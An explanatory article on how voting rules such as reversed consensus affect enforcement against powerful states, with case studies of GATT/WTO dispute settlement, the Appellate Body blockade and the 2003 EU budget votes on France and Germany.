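# Enforcing international rules against powerful states that seek exemptions

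## How a voting rule decides whether a powerful state is bound

International rules are commitments that states make to one another in treaties and through organisations such as the United Nations (UN). A rule formally applies equally to every state that accepts it, but large states can escape rules more easily than small ones because they can often block the vote that would penalise them, threaten the states that would carry out the penalty, or leave. Since the 1940s negotiators have tried to counter this by changing what happens when a vote fails. Usually a rule or penalty takes effect only if enough states vote for it, but under a reversed procedure it takes effect unless enough states vote to stop it. The main cases are trade rulings, European Union budget penalties and the UN sanctions on Iran. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to study older agreements with the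 same problem in mind, because any AI treaty would have to bind the states that lead in AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is one such study.

A powerful state here means one that could seriously damage the arrangement meant to bind it by refusing, retaliating or leaving. An exemption is any release from a rule that other states must follow.

### Consent, and the missing police

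States take on most of their international obligations by agreeing to them. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, a treaty binds its parties but creates no obligations for other states without their consent. In *The ethics of state consent to international law*, the philosopher Carmen Pavel (2025) points out that a state consents in several steps: its negotiators accept a text, the head of its delegation signs it, and its own institutions then ratify it. The state can stop at any step. The United States, for example, took part in negotiating the statute of the International Criminal Court but declined to ratify it.

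A few rules bind states that never agreed to them. Customary law, which grows out of general practice that states regard as obligatory, binds every state that did not object openly and consistently while the custom was forming. No state can opt out of certain prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery. Every UN member has also agreed in advance, in the United Nations Charter, to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for peace and security. In *Against Consent* (2012), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman regards these as minor exceptions to the principle that rules bind only the states that consent to them. He objects to the principle itself because, if any state can refuse a proposed rule, only changes that benefit every affected state will pass. The usual defence is that requiring consent lets weak states resist strong ones. That is a fair point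 about new rules, but requiring consent helps a weak state much less once a strong one has broken a rule that both accepted.

No world police force exists to enforce international rules. The Security Council can authorise force, but it depends on members to supply the troops. It also relies on each national government to put its economic sanctions into effect at home. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, according to its *How the Court Works* (2023).

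Enforcement therefore consists of milder measures. Normally, inspectors, judges or officials first establish that a state broke a rule. A penalty may follow, such as a fine or a sanction. The state may also lose some benefit of membership or, in the extreme case, membership itself. In *Outcasting* (2011), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the law professors Hathaway and Shapiro argue that denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation is real law enforcement and can motivate states as strongly as physical force. Their leading example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a state that wins a case may withdraw trade benefits from the loser in proportion to the harm.

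Exclusion works well when the excluded state loses more than the remaining members do, which is often not the case with a powerful state. *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (2011), a reply on the blog Opinio Juris, points out that Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that countries which contribute a great deal to an arrangement are less likely to be excluded from it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) collected data on organisations that suspended members for coups, rights violations and similar offences. They found that suspensions were rare even though the offences were common, and they argue that organisations are more likely to suspend less powerful offenders.

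### Four routes to an exemption

The most open way to exempt a state is to write the exemption into the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. A single state can get a similar exemption through a reservation, a declaration on joining a treaty that a particular clause will not apply to it. China and Russia, among others, filed reservations to the Vienna Convention clause that would send certain disputes about the validity of treaties to the International Court of Justice.

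Members can also grant an exemption by vote. The WTO can waive a member's obligation if three-quarters of the members agree, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can let a state that is behind on its dues keep its vote if the reasons were beyond its control. São Tomé and Príncipe currently has this exemption, according to the human rights organisation ISHR.

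A state can also be exempt in practice because nobody enforces the rules against it. Pavel notes that the Security Council has enforced rulings of the International Court of Justice against Libya and Nigeria but not against the United States. The Council's inaction was enough to exempt the United States, although no clause or vote released it from those rulings. The United States is one of the Council's five permanent members, along with China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and each of them can block action by voting no.

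Finally, a state can release itself from a rule by leaving or by obstructing. The United States lost a case, *Avena*, under the protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over consular disputes, and then withdrew from the protocol. Canada narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction two days before it adopted a law that let it board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters. Russia stayed in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that when economically powerful states withdraw, the organisation tends to survive, often because it reforms or the state returns. A state can therefore threaten to leave as a way to seek better terms.

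Reversing a vote, so that enforcement proceeds unless a majority blocks it, affects these routes very unevenly. It directly addresses non-enforcement, since inaction no longer lets the accused state off. It also makes a release by vote harder to get, because the state must now assemble the majority itself. It does not change the clauses already in the text or the right to leave. A powerful state may leave more readily once the less visible ways to avoid the rules are gone.

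### The rules themselves

Under a positive vote, a measure passes only if enough states vote in favour. The threshold may be a simple majority, two-thirds or some higher share, and some states' votes may count for more than others'. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on the size of each economy, some decisions need 85% of the vote. The United States has enough votes to block these decisions alone, and Forethought notes that no other country does.

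A veto lets one voter block a decision that the rest support. The permanent members of the Security Council have a formal veto. Under ordinary consensus, every member has something close to one, because a decision passes only when no member formally objects (Hinrich Foundation, *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?*). Gould (2016) found that more than 40% of the international organisations in her sample used consensus in 2012, and that its use had risen abruptly since 1990.

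Under a reversed majority, a proposed measure takes effect unless a set majority votes against it. Reversed consensus, also called negative consensus, is the strictest version because the measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. Default adoption applies the same idea to rules instead of penalties, so a new rule or amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough states object.

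These devices do not inherently favour enforcement. Under a default rule in the Vienna Convention, a state that does not object to a reservation within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted it, which helps the state that wants the exemption.

The same logic applies where states do not vote. Guzman gives the example of fishing rights. States had failed to agree on effective conservation because each could refuse and go on fishing. Iceland claimed exclusive rights out to 12 nautical miles, then 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975, despite clashes with Britain and a 1974 ruling in Britain's favour. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1982, 55 states had declared 200-mile economic zones. Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the extension of coastal rights, but they could no longer preserve the old arrangement by withholding consent, and the UN convention of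 that year accepted the 200-mile zone. The coastal states' claims had changed what happened when states failed to agree, which a reversed vote does deliberately and in advance.

But a powerful state usually has to consent to the reversed vote first. According to Forethought, unanimity makes it easy to persuade states to join but hard to decide anything afterwards, while majority rule does the opposite. A reversed vote on penalties is an extreme case of this trade-off, because it produces decisions very quickly and so frightens states that expect to be accused.

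### An automatic penalty in the UN Charter

Since its foundation, the UN has had one penalty that takes effect without a vote. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its unpaid dues reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly has to act only to lift the penalty.

The rule works against smaller states. Venezuela has lost its vote, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its arrears at $38 million, the highest after those of the United States. Reuters (2026) reported that in February 2026 the United States had paid about $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed to the UN. The United States still kept its vote. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, on the specialist blog Casque Bleu, calculated that US arrears at the end of September 2025 fell just short of the threshold for 2026. The threshold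 is two years of a member's own dues, so the largest contributor can withhold the largest sum before it loses its vote.

The penalty would also have little effect on the United States because it applies only in the General Assembly. GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* quotes an expert who considers it more symbolic than practical, since the United States would keep its permanent seat on the Security Council. So even when the default outcome goes against a powerful state, it can have little effect if the threshold for the penalty is lenient and the penalty is small.

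### A council of ten

Suppose a council has ten members with one vote each. Officials have found that its largest member broke a rule, and they propose a penalty. Four members depend on the accused for trade or protection and always side with it. The other five want the penalty. All voting thresholds are calculated from the total number of members entitled to vote.

Under a positive two-thirds vote, the penalty needs seven of the ten votes. It gets five, so the accused escapes. Three allies would have been enough, because if the accused and three others withhold support, only six members remain in favour. If the council excludes the accused from voting, the penalty needs six of the remaining nine votes. The accused then needs four allies to block it, and since it has four, the penalty still fails with five votes.

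If every member holds a veto, the accused needs no allies at all while it can vote. Once excluded, it needs one. (If the accused alone held a veto, excluding it would leave an ordinary two-thirds vote among nine, and it would again need four.)

If the two-thirds vote is reversed, the penalty stands unless seven of the ten members vote against it. The accused and its four dependants have only five votes, so the penalty stands. To escape, the accused would need six allies. Excluding the accused from the vote doesn't change this, because six of the remaining nine members would still have to oppose the penalty. Under reversed consensus, the accused needs all nine other members to oppose the penalty, whether or not it votes.

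| Rule | Accused votes | Allies needed to escape | Accused excluded | Allies needed to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive two-thirds vote | Escapes | 3 | Escapes | 4 |
| Veto for every member | Escapes | 0 | Escapes | 1 |
| Reversed two-thirds majority | Penalty stands | 6 | Penalty stands | 6 |
| Reversed consensus | Penalty stands | 9 | Penalty stands | 9 |

If *n* members may vote and the threshold is *k* votes, a positive vote to impose a penalty fails once *n − k + 1* members withhold support, whereas a reversed vote blocks the penalty only if *k* members oppose it. With ten voters and a threshold of seven, blocking the penalty takes four members under a positive vote and seven under a reversed vote. If the accused state votes, it can be one of those members.

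The voting rule also determines which side an abstention helps. Under the positive vote, a dependent state that does not want to defend its patron in public can abstain, and the penalty still gets only five of the seven votes it needs. Under the reversed vote, an abstention helps the penalty pass, so the accused needs its friends to vote against it openly.

Unequal votes would change the figures. If the accused state held 40% of the votes, it could block a two-thirds vote to impose a penalty on its own, but to overturn a penalty under the reversed rule it would need allies holding nearly another 27% of the total.

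In the Security Council, a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not on decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. It can also block its own expulsion from the UN, because the General Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation.

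Reversed consensus looks unbeatable in the table, but it lets one determined member keep a penalty alive, even a mistaken or malicious one. The reversed two-thirds rule lets the council correct such a mistake, but the accused can also use it to escape a penalty. It has four allies and needs six, so it has to win over or frighten two more members.

### What the vote does not control

All of these figures assume that a proposal has reached the council. The proposer is the person, body or state whose finding or notice must come first. If the officials in the example decide not to accuse the largest member, it escapes under all four rules, even if it has no allies. Reversing the vote makes this stage more important because a proposal is then much more likely to end in a penalty, which gives a powerful state a strong reason to pressure the proposer. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) argued that a reversed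 vote would greatly strengthen the European Commission, the EU's executive, against states that broke the EU's budget rules.

If appointments need consensus, a state that can no longer veto penalties can still block the appointment of the judges, inspectors or officials who make the findings and propose the penalties. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, until only one member remained in 2019, two short of the minimum, as Kerremans (2022) recounts in *Divergence Across the Atlantic*.

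Member states usually have to carry out the penalty themselves, and a country that restricts trade with a large partner hurts its own importers and invites retaliation. Pavel notes that richer states are more likely than poorer ones to impose trade countermeasures that bring about compliance. In the council of ten, the reversed vote produces a valid penalty even though the accused and its four dependants oppose it. If the penalty is a trade restriction, those four may fail to apply it, which would leave their markets open to the accused.

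## 1947–2026: Trade rulings that one state could block, then only all states together

Trade is the only field where governments have tried both extremes, a veto for every member and reversed consensus. From 1948 to 1994, any state that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Since 1995, a losing state that wants to block a ruling has had to persuade every other member to reject it.

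### A veto for the loser

The older system belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the WTO later took over. A member with a complaint could ask for a panel of neutral trade experts, usually three or five, who wrote a legal opinion. Their report became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, by the trade lawyer Hudec (1999), explains that every stage required consensus. The accused state could therefore block the panel, the report or permission for sanctions. Members authorised sanctions only once in GATT's history, for the Netherlands against the United States, and the Dutch never imposed them.

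Despite the veto, most governments that won a ruling got at least part of what they wanted. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) covers all 207 complaints that governments filed from 1948 to 1989. Panels ruled on 80 of them. The members upheld 58 of those rulings, overturned or set aside five, and never acted on 17, usually because the two sides had settled. In the 67 cases where a ruling found a violation and the result is known, the complainant got at least part of what it wanted in 60, although in eight of those 60 the measure expired or fell for unrelated reasons.

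Blocking became common only in GATT's last years. By Hudec's provisional count for 1990 to 1995, members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 panel rulings, including six of the final nine. Governments had already agreed to give up the veto by then, and Hudec thinks they used it freely because it could no longer harm a system they were about to replace. Boklan and Bahri write in *The WTO's Collapsing Judicial and Legislative Wings* that members blocked rulings in almost half of all GATT cases, which is roughly right for the last few years but far too high for the whole period.

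Counting final outcomes hides delays, some of them long. Section 337 of the US tariff act gave American patent holders a special procedure against imports. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, complained, and a panel found that the procedure treated imported goods worse than American ones. In April 1989 the United States blocked the report for the third time (Raghavan, 1989, *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Ruling on Section 337 Proceedings*). The United States lifted the veto that November but tied any change in its law to the outcome of the trade negotiations then under way, according to the trade newsletter SUNS (1989). At the same meeting it blocked Canadian and European requests to retaliate over two other rulings it had lost.

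The European Community also blocked a ruling on bananas. In 1993 a panel ruled against the import quotas of some member states and against the Community's tariff preferences for certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Costa Rica, on behalf of the Latin American exporters, asked for the panel's report to be adopted. SUNS (1993) reported that the Community was still blocking it in October, with support from several of the countries that received the preferences.

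The system's failures mostly involved complaints against the strongest members. According to Hudec and colleagues, nine of 25 well-founded complaints against the United States failed, all in the 1980s, compared with four of 36 against the European Community and none of 21 against developing countries. The veto explains only part of this. In five of the nine failed complaints against the United States, the complainant gave up before a panel had ruled, so a different voting rule for panel reports would not have helped. Hudec and colleagues suggest that small states had more reason to fear retribution and less confidence that they would benefit from winning.

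### Why the United States gave up its veto

The veto had serious defenders, including the European Community. In 1988 the Community conceded that the veto made the loser "both judge and jury in its own case", but thought it equally illogical to bind a state to a panel's interpretation of the rules if the state had never accepted that interpretation (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*). That December, governments agreed to make the creation of panels almost automatic but kept the veto on rulings.

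They changed their minds within a year because of an American law. In 1988 Congress had greatly expanded Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which let the US government decide for itself whether other countries had broken trade rules and then impose sanctions. The other GATT members called a special session to demand a change. The United States replied that GATT's procedures were too slow and weak to protect its trade. Its main complaint was the veto, which it was then using to protect Section 337.

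In Hudec's account, the other governments then offered to remove the veto if the United States stopped imposing sanctions unilaterally. The United States accepted a legal obligation to stop, but would not guarantee that it would always comply. Governments wrote the deal into the agreements they signed in 1994 to create the WTO.

American policy was less contradictory than it looks. Up to 1989 the United States had filed more GATT complaints than any other member, so it stood to gain from rulings that nobody could block. The other members had less reason for optimism, but Hudec thinks they preferred the risk of failure some years later to an almost certain breakdown right away. He saw no sign that governments had become more willing to obey, and warned in 1999 that they would sometimes defy the new rulings as they had the old ones.

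The negotiators also addressed the European worry about panels that rewrote the rules. They let three-quarters of the WTO's members correct the judges by adopting an authoritative interpretation of a provision, but the members have not adopted one in thirty years. Lamp cites a former US negotiator, Andrew Stoler, who recalled that the United States wanted the article on interpretations drafted so that nobody could use it, because it feared that developing countries would undo the agreements.

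### Where the reversed vote applies

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat, makes the decisions. It generally decides by ordinary consensus, but reversed consensus applies at four points in the procedure.

| Step | Article | What happens if members disagree | Who can stop it |
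|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a panel | 6.1 | The complainant gets its panel, at the latest at the second meeting | All members together |
| Adopting a panel report | 16.4 | The report takes effect within 60 days, unless a party appeals | All members together |
| Adopting an appeal report | 17.14 | Both parties must accept the report unconditionally | All members together |
| Authorising retaliation | 22.6 | The winner may withdraw trade benefits from the loser | All members together |
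| Appointing appeal judges | 2.4 and 17.2 | The seat stays empty | Any one member |

A complainant first has to ask the other state for talks. If these fail after 60 days, it can request a panel. The accused state can block the first request but not the second. In May 2026, India blocked China's first request for a panel on Indian tariffs and solar incentives, but China got its panel in June (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). The accused state also can't stall by rejecting panellists, because either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them if the two sides haven't agreed after 20 days.

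After a ruling, the loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months if an arbitrator has to set it. If the loser fails to comply, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary. If they reach no deal within 20 days, the winner can request permission to retaliate. The loser cannot veto that permission, but it can dispute the amount of retaliation, which an arbitrator then sets.

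By 2021 the members had never used reversed consensus to stop any of these steps, according to Boklan and Bahri. This is unsurprising, since the winner would have to join in rejecting a ruling in its own favor. However, the WTO has no prosecutor, so the proposer is always another state, with its own exports and alliances to consider.

### Winning against a large economy

Governments challenged 98 measures in the new system's first three years and four months, or about 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year in GATT's last full years. Hudec attributes the rise partly to the stronger procedure and partly to the many new obligations in the 1994 agreements. A textbook chapter, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2004), credited reversed consensus with making the system probably the most effective form of adjudication in public international law.

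Large members have nevertheless been able to delay compliance. Japan won a ruling on US steel duties in 2001, and the European side won one on US copyright law in 2000. In April 2026 the United States was still filing progress reports on both, its 269th and 244th respectively, according to the US trade office's speaking notes, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026). In each case it promised further talks with Congress. At the same meeting, the EU filed its 207th report on a dispute about genetically modified crops that it lost in 2006. Lamp adds that the United States often complied as narrowly as possible, which forced other members to litigate the same issue repeatedly.

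A rich state can also pay to keep a measure it should have withdrawn. Brazil won a case against US cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate. Brazil then published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs and threatened to suspend some American patents. Under a 2010 agreement, the United States paid $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while most of the subsidies continued. In 2014, the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million to close the case.

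Antigua and Barbuda, an island state of roughly 100,000 people, had far less leverage. It won a ruling against American restrictions on online gambling and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. The winner is supposed to retaliate first in the sector where the violation occurred. Because Antiguan tariffs would have cost American exporters almost nothing while raising prices for Antiguans, the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. WTO members formally authorized this in 2013, and in 2018 Antigua was still asking Washington for a settlement.

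Because of the reversed vote, the United States could not block the authorisation in either case. It also could not block a more recent one, which allowed the EU to retaliate in a dispute over olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, in a newsletter from SUFE, a Shanghai university. But the leverage a winner gains from permission to retaliate depends on the size of its market, and Brazil's was large enough to bring the United States to a deal.

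### The vote that negotiators did not reverse

The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven judges. They serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each case. The WTO rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, but appointments need ordinary consensus, so a single objection can block them.

The United States first declined to renominate its own judges, then blocked the reappointment of other countries' judges, and finally blocked the selection of any new ones. That final step began in 2017, according to the farm broadcaster RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. In EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the EU says a binding appeal has not been guaranteed since 11 December 2019, when too few judges remained to hear a case. The last judge's term later ended.

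The blockade affects panel reports as well as appeals because of the exception in Article 16.4. A panel report takes effect automatically unless one of the parties appeals. If one does, the members may not consider the report until the appeal is over, which can't happen while the appeals court has no judges. The losing party has therefore regained the veto it had under GATT, and it can now use that veto by filing a notice of appeal, without having to object to the report in a meeting.

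The United States has used this route itself. In September 2020 it appealed a ruling on its duties against Canadian softwood lumber, which Boklan and Bahri describe as an attempt to block the panel's decision. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, in the same week that it blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Every other member that loses a case can do the same, so the US block on appointments has given them all an exemption.

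### The American case against the judges

The United States argues that the judges broke the agreement first. The dispute rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish what members agreed to, but USTR argues that the judges issued such rulings anyway. It also argues that this limit protects US sovereignty by keeping the country from being subject to rules that Congress never approved. At a meeting in October 2026, the United States identified 56 examples of such rulings from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says that members did nothing about these breaches even after they had become systemic.

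Much of the anger goes back to anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs a country may put on imports sold below their normal price. American officials calculated these duties by zeroing, a method that ignores sales that were not underpriced and so makes the duty larger. The judges ruled against zeroing several times. Robert Lighthizer, US trade representative in the first Trump administration, complained that other members were using lawsuits to win concessions they could never have negotiated.

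The United States also has procedural complaints. The Appellate Body had written a rule that let its judges finish a case after their terms expired. Boklan and Bahri describe how in March 2020 the United States refused to accept a ruling in favour of Canada, partly because two of the three judges had stayed on in this way. It also argued that the third, Hong Zhao, was ineligible because of her ties to a Chinese state research academy. Boklan and Bahri reply that the members, including the United States, had appointed her by consensus, and that the United States should have objected then.

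The American case is partly persuasive, because reversed consensus made mistaken rulings as final as sound ones. Lamp argues that the quarrel would have mattered much less if members had overruled the judges when they disagreed. For example, an agreed interpretation after the first zeroing case could have avoided decades of litigation. But the United States had helped make that remedy unusable, and by emptying the court it freed itself from sound rulings as well as doubtful ones.

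The other members might be able to outvote the United States. Boklan and Bahri argue that the WTO's existing rules allow decisions without consensus, and they blame the deadlock on members' attachment to consensus. Nobody has forced a vote on the judges. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) notes that members disagree about most of WTO reform but broadly agree on keeping consensus. If they overrode the American veto, they would set a precedent that removed their own.

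### Appeals among volunteers

In 2020 a group of members including the EU, China and Brazil set up a substitute for the empty appeals court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets two states send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants promise in advance to take any appeal against one another to arbitrators instead of the court, and to accept the result.

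The arrangement had 61 members in March 2026, after Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined, and had resolved two appeals, according to *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO release carried by EIN Presswire. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success because the main benefit is that participants have given up the option to block a ruling. Her point is fair, and it matters most for disputes involving China and the EU, which are both powerful enough that they could have stayed outside.

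But the arrangement binds only members that choose to join. The United States has refused, so it can still block a panel ruling against it by appealing. Indonesia and other large exporters were also outside the arrangement in late 2026, when Okonjo-Iweala publicly urged Indonesia to join.

### The position in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges for its Appellate Body. According to the WTO summary of the meeting, the United States again refused, saying it could not accept the Appellate Body operating fully while members were still discussing reform. Colombia replied that reform talks do not suspend the duty to fill vacancies.

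Those talks have restarted but have produced little. Trade β Blog reported in September that there had been no known progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. In October, members held an information session on making panel reports final, which would close the loophole by removing the appeal.

In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), Okonjo-Iweala called it a myth that the system has stopped working, but conceded that an appealed judgment now "goes into the void". Members have filed 55 new cases since the paralysis began. In the two years to March 2026, they adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties settled another eight disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the members to postpone a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles,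 most recently until 17 December, while they look for a settlement. This resembles GATT in the 1980s, when most losing parties cooperated although they did not have to, but it offers little to a state whose opponent refuses to cooperate.

Brazil may soon be in that position. At the November meeting it asked for a panel on US duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States had imposed the duties after investigations under Section 301, the law whose use it had agreed to restrain in exchange for the end of the GATT veto. The United States objected to the panel, which it may do only once, so Brazil can get the panel by asking again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to a court that has no judges.

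## 1997–2005: The EU suspends its budget rules for France and Germany

The European Union's budget rules barred an accused state from most of the votes in its own case, whereas a state that lost a GATT case could block the ruling with its own vote. But each step towards a fine still needed two-thirds of the other governments' votes. In November 2003, Germany and France, the euro area's two largest economies, avoided the last step before sanctions because it fell short of that majority.

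### A pact that Germany wanted

*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) explains why states that share a currency worry about each other's budgets. Markets put less pressure on a government inside a currency union, so it can overspend while the others bear part of the cost. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set clear criteria for joining the euro but contained only general provisions for keeping deficits low afterwards (Heipertz, 2005).

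Theo Waigel, Germany's finance minister, proposed a stricter pact in November 1995, according to CVCE's *The Stability and Growth Pact*. A year later, the weekly *European Voice* reported that he wanted to fill the gaps in the treaty and convince a nervous German public that the euro would be as sound as the Deutschmark.

EU leaders adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in June 1997. It consists of two regulations and a political resolution. A protocol to the treaty already limited annual deficits to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and public debt to 60%. The pact added deadlines. In the resolution, the leaders also invited the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, "always to impose sanctions" on a euro state that failed to correct its deficit. If the Council did not act on a recommendation from the Commission, it was supposed to explain why in writing and publish each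 state's vote.

### The steps to a fine

The Commission is the proposer throughout. It reports on a state's budget, a committee of officials gives an opinion within two weeks, and the Commission then sends the case to the Council. The later steps come from Article 104 of the treaty and the 1997 regulation, both of which appear in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004):

1. The Council decides that an excessive deficit exists.
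2. At the same time it recommends a correction. The state gets at most four months to take effective action, and should normally end the deficit in the year after the Council identified it.
3. If the state has not acted, the Council establishes that it took no effective action (Article 104(8)).
4. Within a month, the Council may give the state formal notice to take specified measures by a deadline (Article 104(9)). Only euro states vote.
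5. Within another two months, the Council may impose sanctions, normally a deposit that earns no interest. The deposit becomes a fine if the state still has an excessive deficit two years later.

The Independent's *France and Germany escape fines for breaking euro rules* put the maximum penalty at 0.5% of GDP, which would have been billions of euros for either country.

From the second step on, the accused state could not vote, and a measure needed two-thirds of the remaining votes. Larger states had more votes, up to ten each. The Commission could sue a state for most breaches of EU law, but the treaty prevented it from suing over an excessive deficit. Enforcement therefore depended on finance ministers, any of whose states might be accused next.

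### Ireland and Portugal

Ireland, a small country with a large budget surplus, was the first euro state whose budget the Council formally criticized. In February 2001 ministers reprimanded it for tax cuts and spending increases that they thought would overheat its economy. They acted under the EU's general economic guidelines, so Ireland did not risk a fine.

A year later Germany's deficit was approaching 3%, and the Commission proposed an early warning. Mitchell writes in *Options for Europe* that ministers concluded on 12 February 2002 that Germany's plans broadly complied with the requirements. They also spared Portugal a warning that day, so at this stage they treated the small state and the large one alike.

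Revised figures then put Portugal's 2001 deficit above 4% of GDP. In November 2002 the Council declared it excessive and recommended a correction. Portugal raised value-added tax, restrained spending and used one-off revenues, and its 2002 deficit came in below 3%. Its economy was weakening at the time, and by October 2003 the Commission expected output to shrink by 0.8% that year. A US diplomatic cable from the same month, published by the news site Scoop, said Commission staff were still keeping Portugal "on the hook" for lasting cuts.

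Portugal brought its deficit under the limit quickly in a weak economy, while Germany and France got more time. But Portugal never reached the stage of formal notice, so its case does not prove that ministers would have voted to punish a small state.

### The dispute over formal notice

The Council declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. By autumn both countries were clearly going to miss their targets. Agence Europe's *Commission forecasts growth of 1.8% in 2004 in Euro-zone* (2003) reports that the Commission expected both deficits to be 4.2% of GDP in 2003. It expected Germany's to fall to 3.9% in 2004 and 3.4% in 2005, and France's to 3.8% and then 3.6%.

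France had a weaker defence than Germany. The Commission found in October that France had taken no effective action. Germany had adopted measures worth about 1% of GDP by its deadline in May, and the Commission had accepted them at the time. German officials argued that the economy, not their policy, had changed since then. Between spring and autumn the Commission cut its forecast for German growth in 2003 from 0.4% to zero.

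Ministers were due to decide on France's excessive deficit on 4 November but postponed the decision until the 25th. Only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). By then, Germany's case was also on the agenda.

The Commission had already offered both states an extra year, until 2005. In return it wanted to put them on formal notice, which would leave them one step from sanctions. The Commission and the ministers who opposed it were close on the size of the cuts. For 2004 the Commission wanted France to reduce its deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, by 1% of GDP and Germany by 0.8%, while the ministers settled on 0.8% and 0.6%.

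According to a second American cable, from December 2003, in Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, Germany rejected formal notice in any form, even with an assurance that sanctions would not follow automatically if it did its best. France could appear flexible because Germany did most of the arguing. One German official told the American diplomats that the Commission had known since early November that it lacked the votes on France.

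### The votes of 25 November 2003

Ministers negotiated until 4:30 a.m. without reaching a compromise. According to Dutzler and Hable, the Council voted on the Commission's recommendations only because the Commission insisted and most member states supported it.

The official record, the Council of the European Union's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), lists the states that voted in favour each time. It does not separate votes against from abstentions, which had the same effect because adoption required enough votes in favour. *Voorbereiding eurogroep* (Thomas and Todd, 2003), a Commission briefing from earlier that month, gives the number of votes each state had. The table combines these sources for the French case and adds the Commission's budget forecasts.

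| State | Votes | Forecast budget, 2003 (% of GDP) | No effective action | Formal notice | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | Deficit below 1.75 | For | For | – |
| Finland | 3 | Surplus | For | For | – |
| Netherlands | 5 | Deficit 2.6 | For | For | – |
| Spain | 8 | Surplus | For | For | – |
| Belgium | 5 | Surplus | For | For | For |
| Greece | 5 | Deficit below 1.75 | For | For | For |
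| Germany | 10 | Deficit 4.2 | – | – | For |
| Ireland | 3 | Deficit below 1.75 | – | – | For |
| Italy | 10 | Deficit 2.6 | – | – | For |
| Luxembourg | 2 | Deficit below 1.75 | – | – | For |
| Portugal | 5 | Deficit 2.9 | – | – | For |
| Denmark | 3 | Surplus | For | No vote | No vote |
| Sweden | 4 | Surplus | For | No vote | No vote |
| United Kingdom | 10 | Deficit 2.8 | – | No vote | No vote |
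| **Votes in favour** | | | **37 of 77** | **30 of 60** | **40 of 60** |
| **Votes needed** | | | **52** | **40** | **40** |

In the German case France took Germany's place, with the same ten votes, and every other state voted as before.

After both recommendations failed, ministers adopted their own conclusions. They welcomed each country's public promise to bring its deficit below 3% by 2005 and agreed to hold the procedure "in abeyance for the time being". They said they would be ready to give formal notice if either country broke its promise.

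The suspension passed with exactly the votes it needed, so it would have failed if Germany and France had not supported each other. But their votes did not change the outcome on the formal notice. If the rules had barred both countries from voting in either case, supporters of the notice would have had 30 of the remaining 50 votes, short of the 34 needed.

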